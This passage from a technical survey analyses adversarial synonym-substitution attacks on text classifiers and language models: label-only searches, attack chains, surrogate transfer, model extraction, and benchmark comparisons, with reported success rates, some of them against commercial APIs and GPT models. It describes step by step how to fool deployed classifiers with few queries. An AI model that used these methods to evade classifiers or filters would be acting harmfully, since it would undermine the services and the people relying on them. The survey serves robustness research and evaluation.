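A larger *β* gives a wider and safer range. Before building a set, the attacker uses this bound to decide whether a text is worth attacking, with *N* = 5 and *β* = −log *δ*, where *δ* is the allowed chance of error. If all five masked texts keep their label, *p* is 1 and the bound is *δ*^(1/5). PivotAttack sets *δ* to 0.85, which gives a bound of 0.97. With the more usual *δ* of 0.05, the bound would be only 0.55. If the cut-off for giving up is also 0.85, PivotAttack abandons a text after five unchanged labels. It would do so in both cases of the six-word example, although the label can be flipped in both.

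These settings also make the method's guarantee too weak to be useful. The guarantee is that the chosen set is within *ε* of the best one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With *δ* = 0.85 and *ε* = 0.9, the chosen set has at least a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bandit may still be a useful rule of thumb, but the theory doesn't support the particular choices it makes.

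#### What 100 queries achieve

*PivotAttack* compares its method with seven other label-only attacks on 1,000 texts per dataset, with 100 queries per text. The table gives the method's success rate and the highest rate among the other attacks in each case. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small general language model, used both *zero-shot*, with only instructions in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on each task.

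| Dataset | BERT: PivotAttack | Best rival | Qwen zero-shot: PivotAttack | Best rival | Qwen fine-tuned: PivotAttack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 39.7 | 39.0 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Short film reviews | 47.5 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 32.1 | 30.0 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 15.5 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
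| SST-2 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 29.6 | 26.8 |

PivotAttack leads in twelve of these fifteen comparisons, but five of those leads are smaller than a percentage point. The figures are averages over three runs, given without any measure of spread. On Yelp, PivotAttack ties with HyGloadAttack, which combines random starts with estimated gradients, but it replaces fewer words (1.0% versus 2.1%).

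The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo is due more to the target model than to the search. Before any attack, zero-shot Qwen classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly among ten topics, and all eight attacks had success rates of at least 82.7%. If the rate covers only texts that the model first classified correctly, about 237 of the 1,000, then the lead of 0.4 points amounts to about one text. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to 64.0% and roughly halved every attack's success rate.

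Choosing the right words raised the success rate modestly. When the attacker used random words instead of the pivot set, success against a recurrent network fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews. The random version still beat six of the seven rivals on Yelp, so most of the advantage there seems to come from starting at the original text and trying a few replacements, rather than from the bandit.

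In another test, with 300 queries per text on Yelp, the success rate was 15.2% when the attack gave up on some texts early and 13.8% when it attacked every text. This result is harder to explain, because giving up on a text can't change the model's label for it, and the queries saved don't carry over to the next text. The difference may be chance, or the success rate may leave out the abandoned texts, which would inflate the 15.2% figure.

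These rates are far below those of Guo and colleagues, mainly because the two papers differ in how many words an attack may replace. Both test LeapAttack against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 93.6% of texts and replaced 17.0% of the words. In *PivotAttack*, which has a base limit of 10% on replaced words, it succeeded on 37.6% and replaced 5.0%. An attacker who sees only the label can therefore change it for most short reviews within 100 queries, but for only a minority when few words may be replaced.

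### Chaining attackers that succeed on different texts

Different searches fail on different texts, so an attacker can run several in a row. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) looks for the best chain of three attacks from a pool of seven label-only attacks. Each attack starts from the original text and uses whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops when an attack finds a text that changes the label, has at most 10% of its words changed, and has a similarity to the original of at least 0.9.

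Chen and colleagues chose the chain once, on 100 short film reviews with BERT as the target, and then used it unchanged on other models and datasets. There are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains, but they called testing every one impractical and used a genetic algorithm that balances success against the number of changed words. A population of 30 over ten generations allows about 300 evaluations. Testing every chain would have taken no more evaluations and would have been certain to find the best one for those 100 reviews.

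The chosen chain runs HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard finds important words with a model the attacker trains and takes candidate replacements from a masked language model. On one SST-2 review, HQA-Attack's "harmoniously speaking" flipped the label but failed the constraints, and VIWHard's "smoothly speaking" then passed them. HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack were the strongest on their own, but they tended to succeed on the same texts, so chaining them adds little.

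The table compares the success rate of the chain with that of the best single attack, in per cent.

| Target model | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3 / 36.5 | 60.3 / 59.1 | 79.8 / 76.1 | 85.2 / 81.4 |
| Recurrent network | 38.7 / 29.6 | 42.5 / 42.2 | 66.1 / 62.2 | 89.3 / 81.4 |
| DistilBERT | 44.8 / 43.8 | 36.8 / 32.5 | 61.2 / 55.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |
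| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7 / 47.2 | 60.4 / 53.6 | 51.5 / 49.4 | 40.1 / 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0 / 37.5 | 41.2 / 40.4 | 56.5 / 55.8 | 64.2 / 61.3 |

The chain is ahead in all twenty comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but its lead is less than two points in eight of them. With 1,000 texts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of texts alone. Chen and colleagues average over three runs, but their paper and the other two from 2026 report no measure of spread.

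One of their control experiments also conflicts with the main results. On Yahoo, with fine-tuned Qwen as the target, a chain of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 49.5% of texts. HQA-Attack runs first in that chain with the whole budget, so the chain should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, which succeeded on 55.8%. The 6.3-point gap is larger than the winning chain's lead in most of the table, so either the conditions differed or the results vary widely between runs.

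The results in *OASIS* also differ sharply from those in *PivotAttack*, although the papers share two authors. Both papers test five of the same attacks against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo. These attacks succeeded on 89% to 93% of texts with 100 queries in *PivotAttack*, but on only 14% to 49% with 1,000 queries in *OASIS*. The similarity threshold in *OASIS* may account for part of the drop. The 10% cap on replaced words probably accounts for little, because successful attacks in *PivotAttack* replaced only 1% to 4% of the words on average.

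## Can another model's gradients or scores stand in for hidden ones?

In a *transfer attack*, an attacker who can't see a target's gradients or scores runs any kind of search on a surrogate model they have full access to, then sends the resulting text to the target. For example, samples that GBDA optimised on GPT-2 were then tried on BERT.

The two cases of the six-word example show how transfer can fail. Each of the six texts with a single replacement gets the same score in both cases, so an attacker who compared only those scores would think the two models were identical. But one text flips the label in case A and three different texts flip it in case B, so no successful attack on either model works on the other.

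### Three ways to get a surrogate

An attacker can train a surrogate on the same data as the target. This requires no queries to the target, but the attacker must know the task and its classes and have the target's training texts or very similar ones. That is realistic when the target's developers used a public dataset, but much less realistic when a company trained the target on its own records.

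An attacker without such data can instead train a surrogate on the target's answers, which researchers call *model extraction*. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four BERT classifiers this way. They sent each target as many texts as it had been trained on, from 7,098 to 520,000, at an estimated cost of $7 to $520 at Google's prices. For AG News, a copy made with news articles from another source reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 94.5%, and one made with product reviews reached 88.6%. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, found that even random sequences of words can serve as queries if they are adjusted somewhat to suit the task.

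The attacker trains the copy once and can then use it to attack any number of texts. TextFooler took 357 queries per AG News text when it attacked BERT directly, so the 112,000 queries used to train He and colleagues' copy would be enough for direct attacks on about 314 texts. Direct attacks also succeed far more often. Of the adversarial texts that TextFooler found using the copy, only 18.5% fooled the target, or 24.9% when the attacker used five times as many queries to train the copy. Typos placed using the copy's gradient transferred to the target in 47.5% of cases, but they are easier to notice than synonyms.

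The easiest surrogate to obtain is a public model trained for a similar task. The attacker doesn't have to query the target or train anything, but can't adjust the surrogate to the target. Some weaknesses carry over between datasets. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes phrases that lower a classifier's accuracy when an attacker adds them to any text. Phrases optimised on a network trained on SST-2's short film reviews lowered the accuracy of another network, trained on IMDB, by 18% to 34%. However, such phrases are not word replacements, and they don't have to preserve the meaning of the text.

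### Which models share weaknesses?

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how often adversarial texts that fool one classifier also fool another, using 63 classifiers trained on the same data. They attacked each model with PWWS and a genetic algorithm, then tried 500 successful texts on the others. The table gives the percentage of PWWS texts from AG News that also fooled the target, averaged over the models of each type.

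| Surrogate | Target: recurrent, one direction | Recurrent, both directions | Convolutional | BERT and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one direction | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Recurrent, both directions | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT and relatives | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Transfer works best between models of the same type, but even then it fails more often than it succeeds. Adversarial texts made against BERT fooled the convolutional networks twice as often as texts made against those networks fooled BERT. Yuan and colleagues found that the older networks depend on a few keywords, while BERT and its relatives rely on more words, so replacing a keyword can be enough to fool an older network but not BERT. The table doesn't support their description of BERT's texts as slightly worse at transferring than other models'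 texts, since BERT was the second-best of the three surrogates from other types for each of the three older types.

Yuan and colleagues changed one property of a model at a time to measure how much each affected transfer. Their baseline was transfer between two versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. With PWWS on AG News, changing the tokenisation lowered transfer by 28.6 percentage points, the architecture by 19.7, the embeddings by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. With the genetic algorithm, the order was the same but the losses were only 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the order is better established than the size of the effects.

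Tokenisation matters because it determines how a model represents a replacement word. Yuan and colleagues found that replacing "glorious" with "splendiferous" was effective. A word-level model whose training data didn't include "splendiferous" may treat it as an unknown word and lose the evidence of praise. BERT splits rare words into pieces, some of which it may have learned from "splendid", and a character-level model processes the shared letters directly. Adversarial texts made against word-level models fooled character-level models in only about 22% of cases.

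A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. When He and colleagues copied a BERT-base classifier with another BERT-base model, the copy was 90.5% accurate and 47.5% of the typo texts transferred. A BERT-large copy was 90.7% accurate, but only 37.2% transferred. Training the copy on labels alone, without the target's probabilities, lowered accuracy on AG News by only half a point but cut transfer from 47.5% to 33.0%. The probabilities show how close each text lies to the boundary between classes, which an attacker needs the surrogate to get right.

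#### Leaving a margin

Most searches stop at the first text that flips the label, which is usually just past the surrogate's boundary, so a small difference between the models can make the attack fail on the target. Suppose the surrogate is the model from case B, and the target is identical except that its penalty for "good" with "decent" is 0.9 instead of 1.1. "A good film with decent acting" scores −0.1 on the surrogate but 0.1 on the target, so it fails. "A good picture with decent acting" changes one more word and scores −0.3 on the surrogate and −0.1 on the target, so it transfers. A search that stops early, or restores every word it can, returns the first of these texts.

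An attacker can also search on several surrogates at once, because a text that fools all of them depends less on any one model's quirks. Yuan and colleagues averaged the surrogates' raw scores and attacked the average. The resulting texts transferred better than those from a single surrogate, and in some settings better than texts from a model identical to the target except for its starting weights. The gains tapered off beyond six surrogates.

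### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues then turned an ensemble of six models into a list of rules, each with a class *y*, a word *w* and a synonym *ŵ*. Let *g*(*x*; *z*) be the ensemble's raw score for class *z*, and let *x̂* be the text *x* after the replacement. The strength of a rule is the average, over all training texts of class *y* that contain *w*, of

*g*(*x*; *y*) − *g*(*x̂*; *y*) + Σ_{*z*≠*y*} [*g*(*x̂*; *z*) − *g*(*x*; *z*)],

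which is the loss for the correct class plus the gains for all the others. To change a new text, the attacker applies the strongest matching rules until 30% of the words have changed. One rule for positive film reviews replaces "brilliant" with "brainy".

For comparison, they also made rules without a model, by counting how often each word occurs in each class of the training data. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of target queries in brackets. Neither set of rules needs target queries.

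| Data and targets | Rules from counts | Rules from ensemble | PWWS | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 39.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 (176) | 82.4 (381) |
| AG News, BERT and relatives | 19.7 | 33.0 | 33.2 (178) | 65.5 (498) |
| Short film reviews, all 63 models | 79.0 | 87.7 | 92.0 (98) | 95.8 (131) |
| Short film reviews, BERT and relatives | 45.1 | 58.3 | 78.5 (98) | 92.8 (167) |

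The rules from the ensemble nearly match PWWS on AG News without any queries. But they use the full 30% allowance on every text, while PWWS stops once the label flips, so the comparison doesn't account for how much each method changes the text. The results from simple counts suggest that many classifiers have the same weakness because they were trained on the same data. If "brainy" never occurs in a positive review, every model trained on those reviews may undervalue it. An attacker whose surrogate was trained on other data can't rely on this shared weakness.

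### SEP-Attack

SEP-Attack, from April 2026, combines several surrogates with a deliberate overshoot. Liu and colleagues used a pool of five models: BERT, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. When one of them was the target, the other four served as surrogates. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw random weight vectors, each with one weight per surrogate, and select four that differ strongly from one another.
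2. For a weight vector *w*, measure the surrogates' joint confidence in the correct class *y* as δ(*x*) = Σ_*n* *w*_*n* [*p*_*n*(*y*|*x*) − max_{*y*′≠*y*} *p*_*n*(*y*′|*x*)], where *p*_*n* is the probability from surrogate *n*.
3. Delete each word in turn to see how δ changes, and draw a random order that tends to put influential words first.
4. Replace the words in this order, each time with the synonym that lowers δ the most, until the change to the text exceeds 20%.
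5. Restore original words one by one, always choosing the restoration that leaves δ lowest, until the change is back within 15%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times for each weight vector, which gives 40 texts.
7. Rank these texts by how low δ stays, on average, after a further small change, and send the best ten to the target.

The first step uses a *determinantal point process*, which favours sets of vectors that span a large volume. With two surrogates, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) get a value of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) get 0.01 because they point in nearly the same direction.

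The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT. An attack with ten queries counts as successful if any of its ten texts fools the target.

| Dataset | Bayesian optimisation, 100 queries | TextFooler on an ensemble, 10 | Yuan and colleagues' rules, 10 | SEP-Attack, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 61.7 | 19.1 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| AG News | 40.5 | 12.7 | 22.4 | 58.8 |
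| Yelp | 44.0 | 27.5 | 42.7 | 93.0 |
| IMDB | 45.4 | 37.4 | 25.9 | 99.1 |

Much of the large lead on long reviews comes from the cap of 100 queries. In its own tests, Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 99.6% of IMDB reviews, but needed an average of at least 339 queries. Reaching the same success rate with ten queries is still a large saving, but it depends on good surrogates, and here the surrogates and the target probably learned from the same datasets.

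Tests on two commercial sentiment services, with 100 Yelp reviews each, are closer to a real attack. SEP-Attack succeeded on 75.3% of the reviews against Google Cloud, compared with 37.1% for the best attack with 100 queries. Against Alibaba Cloud, the rates were 64.1% and 59.8%, a difference of about four reviews. General language models were about as vulnerable as these services on Yelp reviews, with success rates of 65.0% against Llama 3, 72.9% against Mistral 7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On AG News, their rates were 32% to 42%, compared with 58.8% against BERT. All three general models date from 2024 or earlier.

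The overshoot seems to matter more than the final ranking of candidates. On AG News, raising the overshoot limit from 17.5% to 20% increased success from 50.2% to 58.8%, while the ranking added only 0.4 points, or about two texts. For a text of up to 50 words, the ranking tests only one small change per candidate, which is weak evidence of how well the candidate will transfer. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking adds 6.4 points on Yelp, but this gain assumes a 99.1% success rate for the full method, while their main results give 93.0%.

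### When the target's labels aren't fixed

A general language model may answer "happy" when the instructions allow only "joy", "love" and four other emotions. Other classifiers return several labels at once. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed TDOA for such targets. The attacker trains a surrogate on broad groups of labels instead of the labels themselves:

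1. Send 50 texts to the target and record the labels.
2. Turn each text and its labels into vectors and join the two.
3. Sort the joined vectors into three clusters, and treat the cluster as the text's coarse label. One cluster might hold most of the positive emotions.
4. Train a transformer to predict the coarse label from the text.
5. For a text to be attacked, find the *farthest label*, the cluster whose texts are on average least similar to it.
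6. Rank the words by how much deleting each one raises the surrogate's probability for the farthest label, then replace them in that order with the synonyms that raise it most.
7. Stop when the surrogate's label changes or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary transfer attack on a text near the surrogate's boundary stops after a change too small to affect the target. Aiming at the farthest label gives the search a better direction, and it raised average success against language models from 37% to 46%. But it doesn't ensure a margin, because the search still stops at step 7 as soon as the surrogate's label changes.

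They also replaced the trained surrogate with ready-made models, using public emotion classifiers trained on the same dataset as the target, or the language model Claude when the target was a GPT model. Success against the GPT models fell by about 23 points on average, and the share of original labels removed from the multi-label classifiers' answers fell by about 26 points. This is the most direct evidence that a surrogate trained on the target's answers beats an unrelated one. The result is puzzling because sharing the target's training data should have helped the emotion classifiers, yet the surrogate that beat them learned from only 50 texts. With the stated batch size of 32 and three passes through the data, its training amounted to six weight updates.

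### What a few target queries add

With TDOA, we can also compare sending one text to the target with trying up to five. SST-5 contains film reviews labeled with five grades, from very negative to very positive. The last column shows CE Attack, a label-only method that queries the target throughout its search.

| Dataset and target | TDOA, 1 query | TDOA, 5 queries | CE Attack (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
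| Emotion, GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (17) |
| Emotion, GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15) |
| SST-5, GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12) |
| SST-5, GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16) |

Four more attempts raise the success rate by 23 to 30 percentage points. If the five texts succeeded independently, each with the first one's 40.8% chance, the rate for GPT-4o on Emotion would be 1 − 0.592⁵ = 93%. The actual rate is 63.7%, which suggests that the candidates tend to fail on the same originals. Ten candidates from one surrogate may therefore succeed on fewer originals than a few from different surrogates.

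These tests count any change of label as a success, even one from "very negative" to "negative". Language models may switch between neighbouring grades after any small edit. Wang and colleagues report no control with random synonyms, which would show how much of the success comes from the surrogate.

The query counts also leave out the 50 texts that the target labels at the start. If an attacker has only one text to change, these bring the five-query version to 55 queries, more than three times as many as CE Attack needs. If the attacker has a thousand texts, they add one query for every twenty texts.

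## Which search succeeds most often for its cost, and how much is due to the candidate list?

A fair comparison gives every search the same target, candidates and constraints. Yoo and colleagues compared ten searches this way in 2020. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs.

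Each search ran in three candidate spaces. The embedding space took neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The other two took candidates from WordNet and HowNet respectively, and didn't test the similarity of single words. In all three, a replacement had to keep the part of speech, and the changed text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, measured by a sentence encoder for WordNet and by BERTScore for the other two. No search could replace a stop word or change the same word twice. The three spaces and five pairs of target and dataset gave 15 settings.

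Eight of the benchmark's ten searches use enumeration, including the one that ranks words by gradient. The other two, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm, use sampling. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how HotFlip or GBDA would have done under the same conditions.

### Ten searches on the same reviews

The table shows results for BERT on Yelp with embedding candidates and no limit on queries. The number of queries is an average over each search's successful attacks. The share of replaced words covers only reviews where all ten searches succeeded.

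| Search | Success (%) | Queries | Words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 | 61 | 8.2 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2 | 55 | 6.2 |
| Ranking by unknown-word token | 33.2 | 187 | 6.5 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7 | 189 | 6.9 |
| PWWS | 35.3 | 259 | 4.4 |
| Greedy | 39.5 | 810 | 3.4 |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0 | 2,857 | 3.3 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 | 5,546 | 3.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6 | 5,098 | 5.1 |
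| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 20,279 | 6.6 |

Each further gain in success takes far more queries than the last. Greedy search raises the success rate on reviews by 6.3 percentage points over ranking by unknown-word token, but takes about four times as many queries. Beam search with a width of 8 adds another 3.2 points and takes seven times as many queries as greedy search. The particle swarm has a success rate 14 points higher than gradient ranking and takes about 370 times as many queries.

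Here, the genetic algorithm needs almost as many queries as the wide beam but succeeds less often than greedy search. Each mutation changes only one word, so 20 rounds may be too few for a review of more than a hundred words. The genetic algorithm beat the wide beam in only one of the 15 settings, by 0.4 points.

The swarm has the highest success rate but replaces twice as many words as beam search on the same reviews. Its texts also read worse. With WordNet candidates, the swarm raised perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) by 111%, and the wide beam raised it by 46%.

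### Text length and the query budget

The searches rank differently on shorter texts. The next table gives success rates against BERT, in per cent, in all nine settings. "Emb." stands for the embedding space.

| Search | Yelp: Emb. | WordNet | HowNet | Short reviews: Emb. | WordNet | HowNet | SNLI: Emb. | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 | 17.6 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 18.3 | 46.2 | 82.6 |
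| Ranking by gradient | 33.2 | 53.7 | 77.6 | 19.8 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 18.8 | 46.9 | 68.4 |
| Ranking by unknown-word token | 33.2 | 55.3 | 92.3 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 47.3 | 85.1 |
| Greedy | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 | 20.6 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 19.8 | 49.6 | 87.3 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 21.8 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 20.1 | 52.6 | 89.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 | 21.8 | 65.6 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 89.0 |
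| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 21.8 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 20.1 | 51.9 | 89.1 |

On short reviews with embedding candidates, the wide beam reaches a 21.8% success rate with 175 queries, and the genetic algorithm and the swarm reach the same rate with 516 and 2,413. The three different searches probably tie because they have found nearly every review that allowed replacements can flip. Greedy search reaches 20.6% with 35 queries.

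Ranking can waste queries on a single sentence because it takes one query per word, even for words that have no candidates, whereas greedy search queries only actual replacements. On SNLI with embedding candidates, greedy search took 7 queries and succeeded in 19.8% of cases, while ranking by unknown-word token took 22 and succeeded in 19.3%. PWWS also took more queries than greedy search in eight of the nine settings with short texts, and its success rate was 1.5 points lower on average over all 15 settings.

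Yoo and colleagues report that the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as the wide beam on average, after leaving out one extreme setting, and its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. Nearly all of that difference comes from the long Yelp texts, where it averages 2.8 points across six settings, compared with 0.1 across the other nine. Zang and colleagues had reported that the swarm outperformed the genetic algorithm when both ran for the same number of rounds, but this advantage also depends on text length. Against BERT on Yelp, the swarm's success rate was 7 to 13 points higher, with 3.5 to 5.7 times as many queries. On short reviews and SNLI, the two success rates were never more than 2.4 points apart.

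With a fixed query budget (up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other two datasets), the searches that need fewer queries look better. On Yelp and the short reviews, ranked searches had the highest success rates at small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The two sampling methods had lower success rates. Random order and gradient ranking did best at the smallest budgets because they use no queries to order the words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences, and ranked search for longer texts or when time is short. If only success matters, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization.

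### What does the gradient add to a ranking?

On Yelp with embedding candidates, ranking words by gradient had the same success rate as ranking them by replacing each with the unknown-word token, but it took 132 fewer queries. A review has roughly that many words, so almost all of the difference came from not querying the model once per word to rank them.

Yoo and colleagues write that ranking by unknown-word token or by deletion did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 settings, which makes both good substitutes for an attacker without full access. Their figures match that count for the unknown-word token, which did worse in only three settings, all on short film reviews. Deletion did at least as well in only nine settings. Neither method trailed gradient ranking by more than 3 points.

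Gradient ranking did much worse with HowNet candidates. On SNLI it succeeded in 68.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for replacing words in random order. Yoo and colleagues don't explain this gap. It shouldn't be because gradient ranking ignores which candidates a word has, since random order ignores them too.

These results cover attacks that use the gradient only to choose which words to replace. TextGrad, which also uses the gradient to choose the replacements, did beat a ranked greedy search in Hou and colleagues' tests.

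### A longer list beats a better search

Greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with embedding candidates, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The spread across candidate lists was wider on the short reviews (58 points) and SNLI (68 points). With the same candidate list and dataset, the best and worst searches differed by 2 to 34 points. The LSTM was easier to fool but showed the same pattern, with greedy search succeeding on 53.0%, 80.0% and 98.2% of Yelp reviews.

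A weak search method can look like a large advance when it is compared with a method that uses different candidates. On Yelp, attacking words in random order with WordNet candidates succeeds on 53.9% of reviews and takes 118 queries, while a particle swarm with embedding candidates succeeds on 47.2% and takes 20,279. Yet random order is one of the weakest methods in both search spaces. This is why Yoo and colleagues object to studies that change the search space and the search method together.

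Something like this happened with TextFooler. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for it than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic algorithm. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested both searches against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews. They ran both with TextFooler's constraints, and both again with a much stricter set.

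| Search | TextFooler's constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's ranked search | 91.1%, 77 queries | 10.6%, 27 queries |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0%, 3,226 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

The genetic algorithm has the higher success rate in both comparisons, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser constraints. Changing the search method shifts the success rate by 3.9 or 1.4 points, compared with more than 80 points for changing the constraints. Even the 3.9-point difference is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Morris and colleagues report a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on this dataset, which differs by 4.5 points from their other result for what should be the same attack.

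The size of a search space depends on how an attack filters candidate words as well as where it gets them. Maheshwary and colleagues ran their own search in the space of each attack they compared it with. Against BERT on IMDB, it succeeded in 71.1% of cases in the genetic algorithm's space and 98.4% in TextFooler's. Both spaces take their words from the counter-fitted embeddings, so the gap comes from how the two attacks filter them. Yoo and colleagues' three spaces also differ in their constraints, so the rise from 39.5% to 93.2% isn't due to HowNet's word list alone.

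The search matters more when there is more to choose from. On short reviews with HowNet candidates, greedy search succeeded 25 points more often than ranking by unknown-word token. PWWS, which looks at the candidates before it orders the words, succeeded 20 points more often than that ranking. The BERTScore limit probably explains this, since a 20-word review allows only a few replacements before its score falls below 0.9, and a ranked search may use them up on important words with weak candidates. On Yelp, where the limit allows more replacements, the gap between greedy and ranked search was less than a point.

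### How many of the extra successes are real?

Longer lists also contain worse words. Yoo and colleagues skipped the single-word test for WordNet and HowNet, partly because they assumed that a curated database supplies words of similar meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022) found otherwise for WordNet in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, which examined 4,140 AG News texts in which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in some other sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend", which matches the sense used, but also "urge", which matches a different one.

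Chiang and Lee also looked at the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings for words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, the 30 included 0.22 WordNet synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word, while the remaining 27 were none of these. BERT's top 30 guesses for a hidden word included even fewer synonyms in the right sense, 0.08 on average, and occasionally an antonym.

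These figures probably overstate the problem. Chiang and Lee count a word as a synonym only if WordNet lists it, and WordNet has gaps, such as the missing entry for "pie". They also had a program guess the sense of each word, and a wrong guess could make a good replacement count as a bad one. Even if the true share of usable words were several times higher, though, most of the list would still be unusable. A similarity threshold of 0.9 removes nearly all of the list, so Yoo and colleagues' embedding space should be much cleaner than their other two.

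Morris and colleagues showed judges each text before and after an attack and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They propose a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. In one example, a film described as a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They also warn that people who are asked only how similar two texts are may give a high rating just because most of the words match.

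A grammar checker also found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. Their version of TextFooler keeps the same search, but a replacement needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, the two texts need a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.98, and the grammar checker must find no new errors. The table gives the success rates against BERT in per cent and shows the effect of removing one test.

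| Dataset | TextFooler | All three strict tests | Without the word test | Without the sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

The average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on the short reviews. Judges could still spot altered short reviews 58.8% of the time. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points, so the two similarity tests account for nearly all of the effect on success, and the single-word test accounts for most of it.

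Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. At a threshold of 0.9, the average word has fewer than one neighbour, so the attacker often has nothing to try, and the threshold must remove many good synonyms. The 5.3% success rate on Yelp is therefore due as much to the short candidate list as to the model's robustness. TextFooler's 93.2% overstates success because it includes many texts whose meaning has changed. An attacker with a complete list of good synonyms should succeed at a rate somewhere between the two, but neither experiment shows where.

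### Do simple heuristics suffice?

Berger and colleagues questioned whether the search matters at all. They adapted a method from image attacks that estimates a gradient from scores alone. Their version, DiscreteZOO, tries several neighbours of a word, records how much each one helps, and combines these results into a direction. It then moves the word's embedding that way and takes the nearest real word. DiscreteZOO did about as well as the searches in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, and some much simpler rules came surprisingly close.

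In the simplest heuristic, the attacker goes through the words in random order, tries one random candidate for each and keeps it if the score improves. One variant always tries the farthest allowed neighbour, and another always tries the closest. In a stronger version, the attacker returns to the same words and keeps sampling until the label flips or the search reaches a limit. Berger and colleagues describe the heuristics as working "without querying the target function", but that applies only to choosing the candidate, since the attacker still needs a query to check whether the score has improved.

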